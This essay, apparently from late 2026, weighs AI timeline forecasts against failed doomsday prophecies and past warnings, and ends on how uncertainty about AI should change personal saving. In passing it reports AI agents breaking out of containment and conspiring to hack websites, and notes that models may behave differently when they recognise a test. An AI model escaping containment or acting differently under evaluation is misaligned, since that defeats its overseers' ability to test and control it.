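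In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace it predicted. The scenario had the best score on the bug-fixing test reaching 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its market value reached $500 billion about four months late. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75% in July, and to between 70% and 90% in August.

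It is unusual and admirable for forecasters to publish this, with a spreadsheet that others can check. But some of the rise may come from changes in the grading. By August the team had dropped its oldest predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had been among the slowest to come true. The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. In February, the team's preferred method gave 58% to 66%, while counting every prediction equally gave 75%. To its credit, the team thought the lower figure was the better guide.

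Kokotajlo uses the grade to forecast. As the AI Futures Project described it in August, he writes a detailed account of how the future will go, waits, checks whether events are roughly following it, and then speeds up or slows down the rest of the timeline. At 75% of the original pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. The method makes forecasters commit to figures that can turn out wrong. Its weakness is that they must judge whether events are "roughly" on course. The team conceded that a whole chapter on China's government consolidating its AI industry had not come true, but still concluded that the world was following the story more slowly.

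The August forecast lasted less than three months. On November 5, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on deep access to the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times faster, five months ahead of the scenario. Their August model had given this less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the team's. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress.

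A forecaster who sees something they thought had a 4% chance should change their mind a good deal. How much depends on how reliable the observation is, and few people can judge that here. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. A speed-up at the low end of that range would hardly have counted against the August model.

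### Where forecasts stand at the end of 2026

METR's November update found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. If that continued, the current 27 hours would become about 270 hours by November 2027, or nearly seven working weeks.

The estimated growth rate of AI time horizons has held up well to checking. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The time horizons themselves were much less certain, because a plausible error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to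 five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of the curve look more impressive than it was, but gives little reason to doubt the recent part.

The trend is harder to interpret for ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with time horizons estimated from a broader index of AI ability. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Redwood Research had put the gap between METR's tasks and typical work inside AI companies at only two or three times. The disagreement may come partly from the 80% reliability threshold and partly from Naam's use of estimated horizons instead of measured ones.

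There is more agreement that AI lags on tasks where nobody can check the answer quickly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Whether this holds AI back depends on how much of AI research is checkable work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that most of it is. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason. In 2024 models could barely manage high-school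 competition problems, and in 2026 an OpenAI system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Critics reply that AI still doesn't ask deep new questions. Patel answers that the system solved the problem without that ability, and that AI companies care less about deep questions than about which of a thousand small changes makes a model better.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). His median forecast for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo puts the chance of the explosion above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself by many orders of magnitude with a fixed supply of computer chips. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that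 it could.

Even a sympathetic and well-informed host can turn a probability into a date. Patel introduces the debate by saying that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year". In the debate, Kokotajlo says that AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and that it could happen in 2028 or 2029.

### What three uneventful years should change

Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to a "fast world", where transformative AI has a hazard rate of 30% a year, and a 40% chance to a "slow world", where the hazard rate is 3% a year. Three years pass without transformative AI.

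In the fast world, the chance of three such years is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. In the slow world it is 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 91%. Multiplying each by its starting probability gives

fast world: 0.60 × 0.343 ≈ 0.206

slow world: 0.40 × 0.913 ≈ 0.365

The new probability of the fast world is its share of the total:

0.206 ÷ (0.206 + 0.365) ≈ 36%

Now suppose that a sign of progress appears which is three times as likely in the fast world as in the slow one. It might be an AI that runs a year-long research project without help. The forecaster multiplies the fast world's figure by three:

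0.617 ÷ (0.617 + 0.365) ≈ 63%

The forecaster's estimate is almost exactly what it was at the start. If the sign had a 60% chance of appearing by then in the fast world and a 20% chance in the slow one, its absence would also have been evidence, cutting the probability of the fast world to 22%. The table shows how each result changes the rest of the forecast.

| Situation | Chance of the fast world | Chance of arrival in the next year | Wait until arrival is more likely than not |
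|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 19% | About 4 years |
| After three uneventful years | 36% | 13% | About 9 years |
| The same, and the sign appears | 63% | 20% | Just under 4 years |
| The same, and the sign does not appear | 22% | 9% | About 15 years |

This forecaster's estimate was "about four years" in both 2027 and 2030, which could look like rescheduling, but itrose and fell with the evidence in between. The uneventful years more than doubled the expected wait, much as I. J. Good's lengthened between 1962 and 1970. It came back down only because of a sign that might never have appeared. The forecaster can count that sign as evidence only if they would also have counted its absence. Harold Camping's followers, by contrast, moved the date of the Rapture within hours and were no less sure of it after it failed to come.

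The calculation is only as reliable as the estimates that go into it. Someone who wants to keep believing in short timelines can decide after the event that almost any news was three times as likely if AI is coming soon. Leland Jensen's sect, which named twenty dates, found confirmation for some of them in this way.

Counting the same evidence twice is a subtler mistake. If the forecaster treats a record test score and the excited essay it inspired as two separate signs, each with a factor of three, the probability of the fast world rises to 84%. In August, Kokotajlo became slightly more confident because three methods of predicting the automated coder gave nearly the same date. But the same few people had chosen the inputs for all three, and they admitted that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Three months later, they were explaining why events had differed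 so much from their model's predictions.

The shortened forecasts of November 2026 aren't independent. Patel, the AI 2027 team and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, all relied on METR's assessment of Anthropic. Cotra thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments, and Patel thanked Thomas Larsen, another *AI 2027* author, for help with researching and writing the essay. The forecasters may all be right, but the fact that three of them changed their minds adds little evidence beyond METR's assessment.

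The size of the update also depends on when the forecaster expected the danger. If the hazard rate in the fast world had been 5% in the first year, 10% in the second and 30% in the third, three uneventful years would have cut the probability of the fast world only from 60% to 50%. Many people with short timelines expect the risk to rise like this, and they are entitled to the smaller update if they said so at the start, but someone who first says in 2030 that the early years carried little risk is rescheduling the prediction.

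### Why survival says little about extinction

People will be able to see whether transformative AI has arrived, as long as they survive it, but nobody survives to record a correct prediction of extinction. If 100 civilisations each faced a 50% chance of destroying themselves within a decade, about 50 would have nobody left ten years later. People in the others would find that every prediction of extinction in their history had failed, and they would find the same record if the danger had been imaginary. All such predictions have failed so far in our own history, but this would be true for anyone able to check.

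Survival is still some evidence about the danger. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every marksman has missed. Although he could only have observed his own survival, he would be right to suspect that they meant to miss. People who survive a long period of danger can likewise suspect that the danger was smaller than they thought.

The danger people fear from AI, however, has not yet been present. Soares and others expect machines much more capable than today's to kill everyone, and the years before such machines exist can't test that claim. They can only show that the machines are taking longer to arrive. One forum commenter made this point by saying that waiting for superintelligence to see if it is safe is like "pulling the trigger to see if the gun is loaded".

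The alternative is to name in advance the signs that should appear before the disaster. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) recalls that 20 years ago sceptical computer scientists, including Aaronson, would have said the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and conspired to hack websites, and when AI solved major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Prize ones. Aaronson says that these things have now happened, and complains that some people respond to each by saying that nobody ever doubted it and choosing a new sign, much as prophets choose a new date when the old one passes.

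But Aaronson is reconstructing those signs from memory. Within a month, some of Jensen's followers misremembered how firmly they had believed, so a 20-year-old memory of what would have changed someone's mind may be unreliable. Even if he remembers them correctly, the signs show only that AI has become powerful and sometimes disobedient, not that it will kill everyone. Testing that claim requires more direct evidence, such as whether more capable models become easier or harder to control.

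### The proposal to chill out in 2028

In mid-2025 a LessWrong member known as Val proposed in *Consider chilling out in 2028* that if the world reached 2028 and things still felt much as they did in 2025, the community should pause and seriously rethink its focus on doom. Val compared this to a stop-loss order, an investor's advance instruction to sell a share if it falls to a certain price. The investor decides while calm, because once the price has fallen they may talk themselves into holding on.

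Val thought that fear of AI might partly express distress that people already had. If so, the situation would always seem to be getting worse, but the end would never come. In 2028 people would say that timelines were a little longer than they had thought but that AGI was still close. Val admitted that this theory was hard to disprove. Val also foresaw the excuse that *AI 2027* had failed to come true because so many people read it and acted. Elizabeth Clare Prophet's followers could similarly say that their prayers had prevented the disaster they expected.

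The main reply was that most forecasters never expected doom by 2028. One commenter said most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 most likely, and about 80% of the predictions on record gave no reason to treat 2028 as a test. Another had a median of 2030 to 2032, put the chance of transformative AI by 2027 at about 10%, and thought that if they reached 2028 safely, they would probably have only a few years left. A third agreed that people were burning out but thought sprinting now and relaxing in 2028 was exactly backwards.

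The reply is correct but incomplete, because a review doesn't have to end in abandoning a forecast. In the example, three uneventful years lowered the forecaster's estimate from 60% to 36%. That drop is a good reason to reconsider a decision about children or a career, even for someone whose median was 2032.

Some commenters also defended Val with the general public in mind. *AI 2027* had its own website, animations and a popular video, and people who found it there would not have seen the later medians on the forums. If 2028 is ordinary, they will have good reason to distrust the sources that gave them such an early date. The commenter who had defended the 2032 to 2037 range agreed that the coverage leaned towards very short timelines, and expected this to cause trouble later.

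A more serious weakness, which Val acknowledged, is that Val never defined "basically like it does today". An investor's stop-loss order works because it triggers at a specific price. With 13 months to go, AI models can do far longer tasks than in mid-2025 and have solved a Millennium Prize problem, so it would be hard to argue that nothing has changed. But Val's question was slightly different. Val wanted to know whether people could tell a worsening situation from a community that always feels things are getting worse, and asked several times what they might observe by 2028 that would help.

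### What a community can do

A few commenters did give useful answers about timelines, writing down observable signs before they knew the outcome. One commenter would expect a longer wait if, by 2027 or 2028, companies were unwilling to start building the next generation of giant data centres, or if the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic stopped growing. Another would be encouraged if progress in algorithms slowed despite the widespread use of AI for coding, since that would suggest AI can't rapidly improve itself. A third expected growth in computing power to slow substantially by about 2030, and suggested 2032 or 2034 as a better review date.

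In the mid-2000s, one commenter expected superintelligence between about 2035 and 2045. By 2018 they had moved away from this forecast because nothing like ChatGPT existed, and they returned to it when ChatGPT appeared. They said in advance that they would update heavily again if AI was still stalled in 2035. People with short timelines ought to update this way, although we have only the commenter's own account of the earlier changes.

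It helps to write probabilities down because people can forget how certain they were, as one of Camping's followers later did. A written "60% by 2033" is harder to misremember than a feeling that things are moving fast. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* also asks for predictions about what should happen before the forecast date. It gives Anthropic some credit for naming a date, defines the prediction precisely enough that it could be proved wrong, and estimates about a 6% chance that it comes true. Without such definitions, a company and its critics could both claim in 2027 to have been right.

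Forecasters need to review their forecasts on fixed dates. Slow progress rarely makes news, so a community that revises its forecasts only when something dramatic happens will tend to revise them in one direction. The AI Futures Project planned to update its forecasts every quarter, but it published its August update late because the team was busy with other work. It hurried out the November update, which contained alarming news, and warned that there might be errors.

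It also has to be safe for forecasters to change their minds. When Kokotajlo wrote in mid-2025 that his timelines had lengthened by about a year, someone asked whether *AI 2027* had honestly reflected his views when it appeared. The question was fair, and he could point to a footnote on the front page stating that the authors' medians were later than 2027. But if people meet every revision with suspicion, forecasters will learn to revise less often or keep their numbers vague.

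Forgiving every error would be no better, since a forecaster could then be wrong for decades without penalty. One solution is to score the forecasts without penalizing revisions. A common method squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If AGI has not arrived by 2029, someone who gave it a 90% chance gets a penalty of 0.81, and someone who gave it 25% gets about 0.06. A forecaster who drops from 90% to 50% halfway through does better than one who stays at 90% until the end. Believers in Jensen's sect who began to doubt him had no comparable way to get credit for it.

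Scores take years to build up, and a community can't score its own extinction. In the meantime, nearer predictions are more useful. Erdil, for example, made two predictions in November that anyone will be able to check. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

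## Whether failed prophecies are a fair comparison for AI forecasts

Many people would not bother to score Kokotajlo's or Erdil's forecasts. They reason that every earlier prediction of the end of the world has failed, so this one will probably fail too. Their argument depends on a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will turn out.

*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 public announcements that the end was near. Laplace's rule of succession, a textbook rule for events that have never happened, estimates the chance of success on the next try by adding one to the number of past successes and dividing by the number of tries plus two. After 200 failed predictions, the chance that the next one comes true is 1 in 202, or about 0.5%. Someone who accepted that figure could keep paying into a pension without reading anything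 about AI.

But the 200 failures are not independent. William Miller and Charles Taze Russell, for example, both counted the days in the Book of Daniel as years, so they partly made the same mistake. Repeated failures of one method are good evidence against that method but much weaker evidence against other methods. The sceptic therefore has to show that AI forecasts are comparable to the prophecies.

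### Doom, paradise and the few who understand

Scholars of religion have been making that case for almost twenty years. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identified three main elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: alienation from the world, longing for a new, heavenly one, and the transformation of human beings into purified bodies fit to live in it. Geraci found all three in popular books about robotics and AI, whose writers were frustrated by the limits of the body and hoped machines would free them from it.

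That describes optimists, but the comparison also applies to people who fear AI. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* treats the hope and the fear as two versions of one belief, since both expect the same inventions to end the world as we know it. Thelot divides stories of the end into six stages: a corrupt present, prophecy, suffering, mortal danger, last-minute rescue and paradise. In the AI version, the rescuers are the few researchers who might make a superintelligence share human values. When the story also includes an imminent date and a call to give up one's career for the cause, it clearly resembles that of the Millerites.

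The philosopher Émile Torres left evangelical Christianity, took up the hope of transcending the body through technology, and later turned against it. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres said that the people who fear AI and the people who want to speed it up belong to one family with one faith.

Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties. This doesn't follow, because the six-stage pattern fits real disasters as well as imaginary ones and so can't be used to distinguish them. Thelot's own example of a secular rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second, and astronomers have good reason to look for asteroids. The COVID-19 pandemic also fits most of the stages, with early warnings, months of suffering and a vaccine at the end.

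The resemblance does show that a story may attract people whether or not it is true. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, Ben Landau-Taylor argues that the demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds the supply. Since the First World War, he writes, careful thinkers have repeatedly described a disaster that is possible in principle, and some of them have then argued that it is close. Journalists and novelists have spread the story without the caveats. The public, he says, gives each apocalypse 20 or 30 years to arrive and then loses interest. If he is right, the popularity of a warning is poor evidence for it. But he also says people should judge each prediction on its technical merits, which the reference-class argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

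### How much survival proves

The usual reply to sceptics is that nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom applied the same reasoning to asteroids and supervolcanoes, and concluded that anyone relying on the historical record will underestimate the danger.

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the historical record is a fair guide to extinction risk, even though people could not have found an extinction in their own past. Suppose a woman fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only big fish. She learns nothing about small fish, because they would have slipped through. But if the net's maker designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish. In the same way, humanity's long past is evidence that extinctions are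 rare.

So the reply about survival is weaker than it sounds, but the sceptic gains little, because the record is a guide only to dangers that were present while it built up. Superintelligent machines were not among them. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculated from 200,000 years of human survival that the chance of natural extinction in any one year is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. They added that they could not guarantee this for risks our ancestors did not face.

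### Trends that hold until they don't

Another reply is that AI forecasters measure things, while prophets relied on revelation. This is true of Dorothy Martin, but Miller published his arithmetic and invited people to check it. However, his arithmetic started from a verse whose meaning no observation could test, whereas anybody could see if AI time horizons stopped doubling next year.

A measured trend can still mislead. A scientific doomsday passed three weeks ago, as DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, had reminded readers it would. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had fitted a curve to about two thousand years of population estimates:

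population in billions ≈ 179 ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

In mid-November 2026 the denominator reaches zero and the predicted population becomes infinite. The predicted date is von Foerster's birthday, which suggests that he was not entirely serious. But the curve stayed close to the actual population for three decades. It gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, when there were about 5.3 billion. For 2020 it gives almost 27 billion, when the actual population was 7.8 billion.

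By the 1970s, demographers who watched birth rates could see that percentage growth was slowing, while anyone who watched only total population would have trusted the curve until the 1990s. This is a reason to watch what drives the AI trend, such as spending on data centres, as well as the trend itself.

Landau-Taylor makes the harsher criticism that forecasters feed wild assumptions into elaborate models and get nothing of value out. He cites Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on transformative AI, in which she acknowledged assuming a "relatively unrealistic" path because it was easier to analyse. His criticism was reasonable for forecasts in 2020 but is less so now that forecasters can measure what AI does. Trends in those measurements still can't settle whether very capable machines would kill people.

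### Specialists who disagree

When a man in Hawaii sued in 2008 to stop the Large Hadron Collider from creating a black hole that would swallow the earth, physicists agreed overwhelmingly that he was wrong. AI researchers have reached no such agreement about the dangers of AI, and those who warn of them include Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. Dismissing both warnings alike ignores this difference in expert opinion.

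But specialists in AI aren't necessarily specialists in how societies respond to it. And although they argue openly, they may share an assumption that none of them is testing. Ozy Brennan, a writer in the Bay Area's AI safety circles, told Religion News Service about parties where "half of the party thinks that the other half is driving humanity extinct." Those guests disagree about whether to work at an AI company, but they may all agree that superintelligence is coming soon, much as Millerites who argued over the date of Christ's return agreed that it was near.

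Torres takes such quarrels as proof of a common faith. Brennan objects that Torres lumps together people with very different expectations. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many people who work on AI safety expect it either to kill everyone or to make everyone immortal. Brennan is right that this is a disagreement about the facts, of a kind that did not exist among the people in Martin's living room. The disagreement is also useful to people deciding what to believe, as long as they listen to more than one side.

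### Which past cases to count

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, complains on his blog Astral Codex Ten that people keep citing old fears that came to nothing, as if these showed AI to be safe. He responds with warnings that people should have taken more seriously, about tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. He argues that for a list of false alarms to support a sceptic's case, the sceptic would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected warnings, and nobody has counted.

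A fair comparison would need a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew how they turned out. Without one, people choose whichever class of past predictions suits them. Religious doomsday dates suggest that an AI forecast has a near-zero chance of coming true. Technology forecasts suggest a higher chance, since many inventions arrived late but did arrive. Expert warnings of disaster have a mixed record. *The credibility of apocalyptic claims*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AI researchers with both evangelical Christians and climate scientists, and a reader's opinion of AI risk will depend heavily on which group the researchers seem to resemble more.

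Four secular cases are more useful than the religious ones because the people who gave the warnings had evidence and the outcomes varied. They also show that whether a warning was right is a separate question from whether people acted wisely on it.

### Paul Ehrlich's famines

Paul Ehrlich was a Stanford biologist known to his colleagues for work on butterflies. According to the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026*, he wrote in 1967 that vast famines would come "sometime between 1970 and 1985" and that hundreds of millions of people would starve. His book *The Population Bomb* appeared in May 1968 and, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation*, eventually sold millions of copies.

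The famines Ehrlich predicted did not come. Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026) reports that large famines killed 29.7 million people in the 1960s and 1.1 million in the 2010s. Most of the 1960s deaths came from a famine in China that had ended years before Ehrlich wrote, so this comparison overstates his error. Still, famines between 1970 and 1985 killed far fewer than the hundreds of millions he predicted.

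Population Connection, a campaign group that Ehrlich helped found, relays his defence that nobody could have foreseen how much new crop varieties would raise harvests. But the head of the US aid agency had named the "Green Revolution" in a speech two months before the book came out, so Ehrlich could have known about it, though he could still have doubted that it would be enough.

Governments took the most drastic action. India sterilised about eight million people in one year from 1976, many of them under threat of losing pay or housing. *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (Demsas, 2026) reports that Ehrlich had wanted the United States to supply helicopters and surgical instruments for compulsory sterilisation there. Indian officials had their own reasons for the campaign, so he does not bear all the blame. But the campaign would have been a terrible policy even if his forecast had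 been sound. Ehrlich himself said that most of the people who would die had already been born, and sterilising their parents could not have fed them.

Some people in rich countries decided not to have children. In 1969 Stephanie Mills announced in a speech at her college graduation in California that the most humane thing she could do was to have none. Her vow was a sincere response to what she had read, and she could have reconsidered it for another 15 years as the famines failed to arrive. Ehrlich had a vasectomy after his first child, which is much harder to reverse than a vow.

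Human Progress (2023) reports that at 90 Ehrlich still thought he had been wrong only about the dates. It compares him with Eliezer Yudkowsky and asks when Yudkowsky would admit to being wrong. The question is fair, though Yudkowsky has at least made a bet with Bryan Caplan that runs to 2030. He also once gave children conceived in 2022 only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. They will reach that age in 2027 and 2028, but the phrase is too vague for their survival to prove him wrong.

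### The year 2000 computer bug

Many older programs stored years as two digits, so computers might have mistaken January 1, 2000 for January 1, 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more finding and fixing the faulty code. Very little went wrong when the day came.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the repairs. Countries such as Italy and South Korea started late and spent less, yet they also had few problems, which suggests that some of the money was wasted. But they relied less on old custom-built systems than the United States did, and they benefited from fixes that software makers had already made for other customers. Some of the faults that people missed were serious. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their babies' risk of Down's syndrome.

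Organisations with old software were wise to check it. A programmer could set a test machine's clock forward to 2000 and see what broke, so nobody had to take the danger on trust. Researchers can test AI models in simulated emergencies, but a model may behave differently when a situation looks like a test, and there is no superintelligence to test yet.

Households had less information. Storing extra food, water and cash for a week or two made sense, since the food would get eaten anyway. Some families moved to remote land and bought generators and years' worth of grain because of rumours of total collapse. They could have known better, since banks and power companies were publishing their test results at the time.

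### War from the air and nuclear war

Fear of nuclear weapons grew out of an older fear of bombers. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, mainly through bombing. Officials later expected 600,000 British deaths in the first two months. When war came in 1939, the government moved about 1.5 million people, mostly children, out of the cities. Within a week, Londoners had some 400,000 cats and dogs put down.

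The bombing came as forecast, but it killed about 60,000 British civilians over the whole war, far fewer than the forecast had suggested. The evacuation was sensible given what the government knew, and many of the children were home by Christmas. The pet owners acted on the same forecast, but they could have waited, because the heavy raids did not begin for another year.

Nobody can say whether the fear of nuclear war was excessive, because most people who felt it named no date. The lack of a nuclear war in the 77 years since the first Soviet test is some evidence that the risk was low. If the risk had been 5% a year, the chance of avoiding war for all 77 years would have been about 2%. At 1% a year, it would have been 46%. The record is therefore strong evidence against an annual risk of 5% or more, but hardly any evidence against a risk of 1%, which most people would still find alarming.

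Landau-Taylor says that no widely accepted expert case remains for nuclear war destroying civilisation, but he is too quick to dismiss the theory that smoke from burning cities would block the sun and ruin harvests. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that famine after a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people.

People's responses to the nuclear threat varied a good deal in quality. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link, which cost almost nothing and was worth having at nearly any level of risk. A family that stocked its basement with two weeks of supplies got some protection from fallout at a modest price, if it did not live near a target. Daniel Ellsberg declined to join a generous pension plan, which did not protect anyone.

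### Early warnings about COVID-19

In January and February 2020, a few people in Europe and America began stocking up on food and canceling trips, and others told them not to panic. Past cases supported that advice. In 1976, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came. SARS in 2003, bird flu in 2005 and another swine flu in 2009 all did less damage in rich countries than many experts had feared.

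By the end of January, however, China had confirmed that the new virus passed between people and had sealed off Wuhan, a city of 11 million. Early estimates suggested that cases were doubling about once a week, a rate that turns 100 infections into more than 100,000 in ten weeks. This calculation was better evidence than the list of earlier scares because it was about this virus. The World Health Organization later estimated that the pandemic had caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021.

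Buying a few weeks of food in February 2020 was wise, and it left more on the shelves for others in March. Larger financial bets did not always pay off, even for people who had foreseen the pandemic. Someone who sold all their shares in late February avoided most of the crash. But American share prices were back at a record by August, and anyone still waiting for the economy to get worse before buying back in had missed the recovery.

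### What people do when they expect an end

These warnings had such different outcomes that they are very weak evidence of how likely AI is to cause a disaster. They are better evidence of how people behave when they expect one. That behaviour depends on what people believe at the time, so a warning that came true can be as informative as one that failed.

Fear of a coming catastrophe seems to reduce saving. A group of atomic scientists uses the Doomsday Clock to show how close they think the world is to catastrophe, which the clock represents as midnight. The economist Joel Slemrod found in 1986 that Americans had saved less when the clock was closer to midnight. The link is suggestive at best, because the scientists had moved the clock only about a dozen times and other things were changing too. But the evidence covers a whole country, where most people didn't belong to a sect.

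Religious cases may be a poor guide to how far people who fear AI will go to prevent a catastrophe. University of British Columbia's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes a study of responses to global threats. People who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it saw greater risks and supported more extreme action to prevent them. Those who thought God controlled the end were less inclined to. Unlike the Millerites, who had nothing to prevent, people who expect AI to kill everyone can name the companies building it.

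Most such people go into research or politics. But in April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about AI causing human extinction. His family and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. Yudkowsky and nearly everyone else in AI safety condemned the attack. One troubled person is no basis for judging a movement, but people who believe that everyone's life is at stake need to be very clear that this belief does not justify violence.

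Warnings can also backfire. Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who announced that AGI was close gave AI companies free publicity and made governments covet the technology. Some of the essay is now dated. It repeats his 2025 view that forecasts of two or three years were absurd, partly because chatbots could not reliably follow the rules of chess, but AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem. His point about publicity has held up better. Altman has said that Yudkowsky, who now wants AGI development shut down, was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI.

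## Hedging personal decisions: savings, study, family and career

People who are unsure about AI have to turn that uncertainty into a number when they choose a pension contribution. One effective altruist proposed multiplying a person's normal saving rate by *X*, the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time they retire. Someone who would normally save 15% of their income, and who puts *X* at 50%, would save 7.5%. The proposer suspected that the rule's result was slightly too low, and it is far too low for people who dread being poor in old age.

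### Testing the saving rule

Imagine a life with two periods, work and retirement. While working, a person saves a share *s* of their income and lives on the rest, 1 − *s*. In retirement they live on what they saved and whatever it has earned. An extra dollar matters less to someone who already has plenty, and economists often capture this by measuring satisfaction as the natural logarithm of spending, ln *c*. The person picks the *s* that makes this total as large as possible:

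ln(1 − *s*) + *X*β ln(*s*)

The weight β (beta) measures how much retirement counts compared with working life. *X* multiplies β because this person expects to need the savings only if transformative AI has not arrived. Investment returns drop out because they add the same amount to the total whatever *s* is.

Saving a little more costs 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) in satisfaction now and adds *X*β ÷ *s* later. At the best level of saving the two are equal, so

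*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *X*β

Someone who saves 15% when *X* is 100% must have a β of 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.176. If *X* falls to 50%, the right-hand side falls to 0.088, and *s* is 0.088 ÷ 1.088, or 8.1%. If *X* is 20%, *s* is 3.4%. The rule gives 7.5% and 3%, so it works well for this person.

Now take someone with a stronger fear of poverty. With ln *c*, an extra dollar is worth twice as much to a person whose spending has halved. With −1/(2*c*²), it is worth eight times as much. The same steps then lead to

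*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = 0.176 × ∛*X*

The cube root of 0.5 is 0.794, which makes the right-hand side 0.140 and *s* 12.3%. At an *X* of 20%, *s* is 9.4%, about three times the figure the rule gives. The table adds a case in between.

| Chance of needing the savings (*X*) | Proposed rule | Mild risk aversion (ln *c*) | Stronger (−1/*c*) | Strongest (−1/(2*c*²)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5% | 8.1% | 11.1% | 12.3% |
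| 20% | 3.0% | 3.4% | 7.3% | 9.4% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 1.7% | 5.3% | 7.6% |

Economists measure risk aversion on a scale where these three cases score 1, 2 and 3. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses values from 0.7 to 2, chosen to cover the reasonable estimates from earlier studies. The last column therefore suits someone more cautious than most people in those studies, as a person with no other income in old age has good reason to be.

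The bottom row is plausible. The philosopher Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) reproduces a forecast in which Daniel Kokotajlo gave about a 10% chance that AI as good as top experts at nearly everything was more than 25 years away. A very cautious 30-year-old who agreed with Kokotajlo would still save about half the normal amount.

The model leaves out a good deal, including state pensions, which would soften the worst case and justify saving less. People in the model also choose only once, at the start, whereas real people can change their minds. The 30-year-old who saves $2,500 a year instead of $5,000 and reconsiders at 40 could catch up by 2060 by saving about $2,230 a year on top of the normal $5,000.

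A more serious problem is that both the rule and the model treat savings as worthless once transformative AI arrives. The industrial revolution was transformative, and people still needed money afterwards. *X* should be the chance of needing the savings. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that transformative AI won't have arrived, and a 30% chance that savings will still matter if it has. Then *X* is 50% plus 30% of the other 50%, or 65%. The rule now gives 9.8% and the logarithmic model 10.3%.

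### Reasons to save more or less

Extinction and abundance are the main reasons to save less, and *X* already allows for both. Someone who has cut their savings from 15% to 8% because AI may kill everyone shouldn't cut them again for the same reason.

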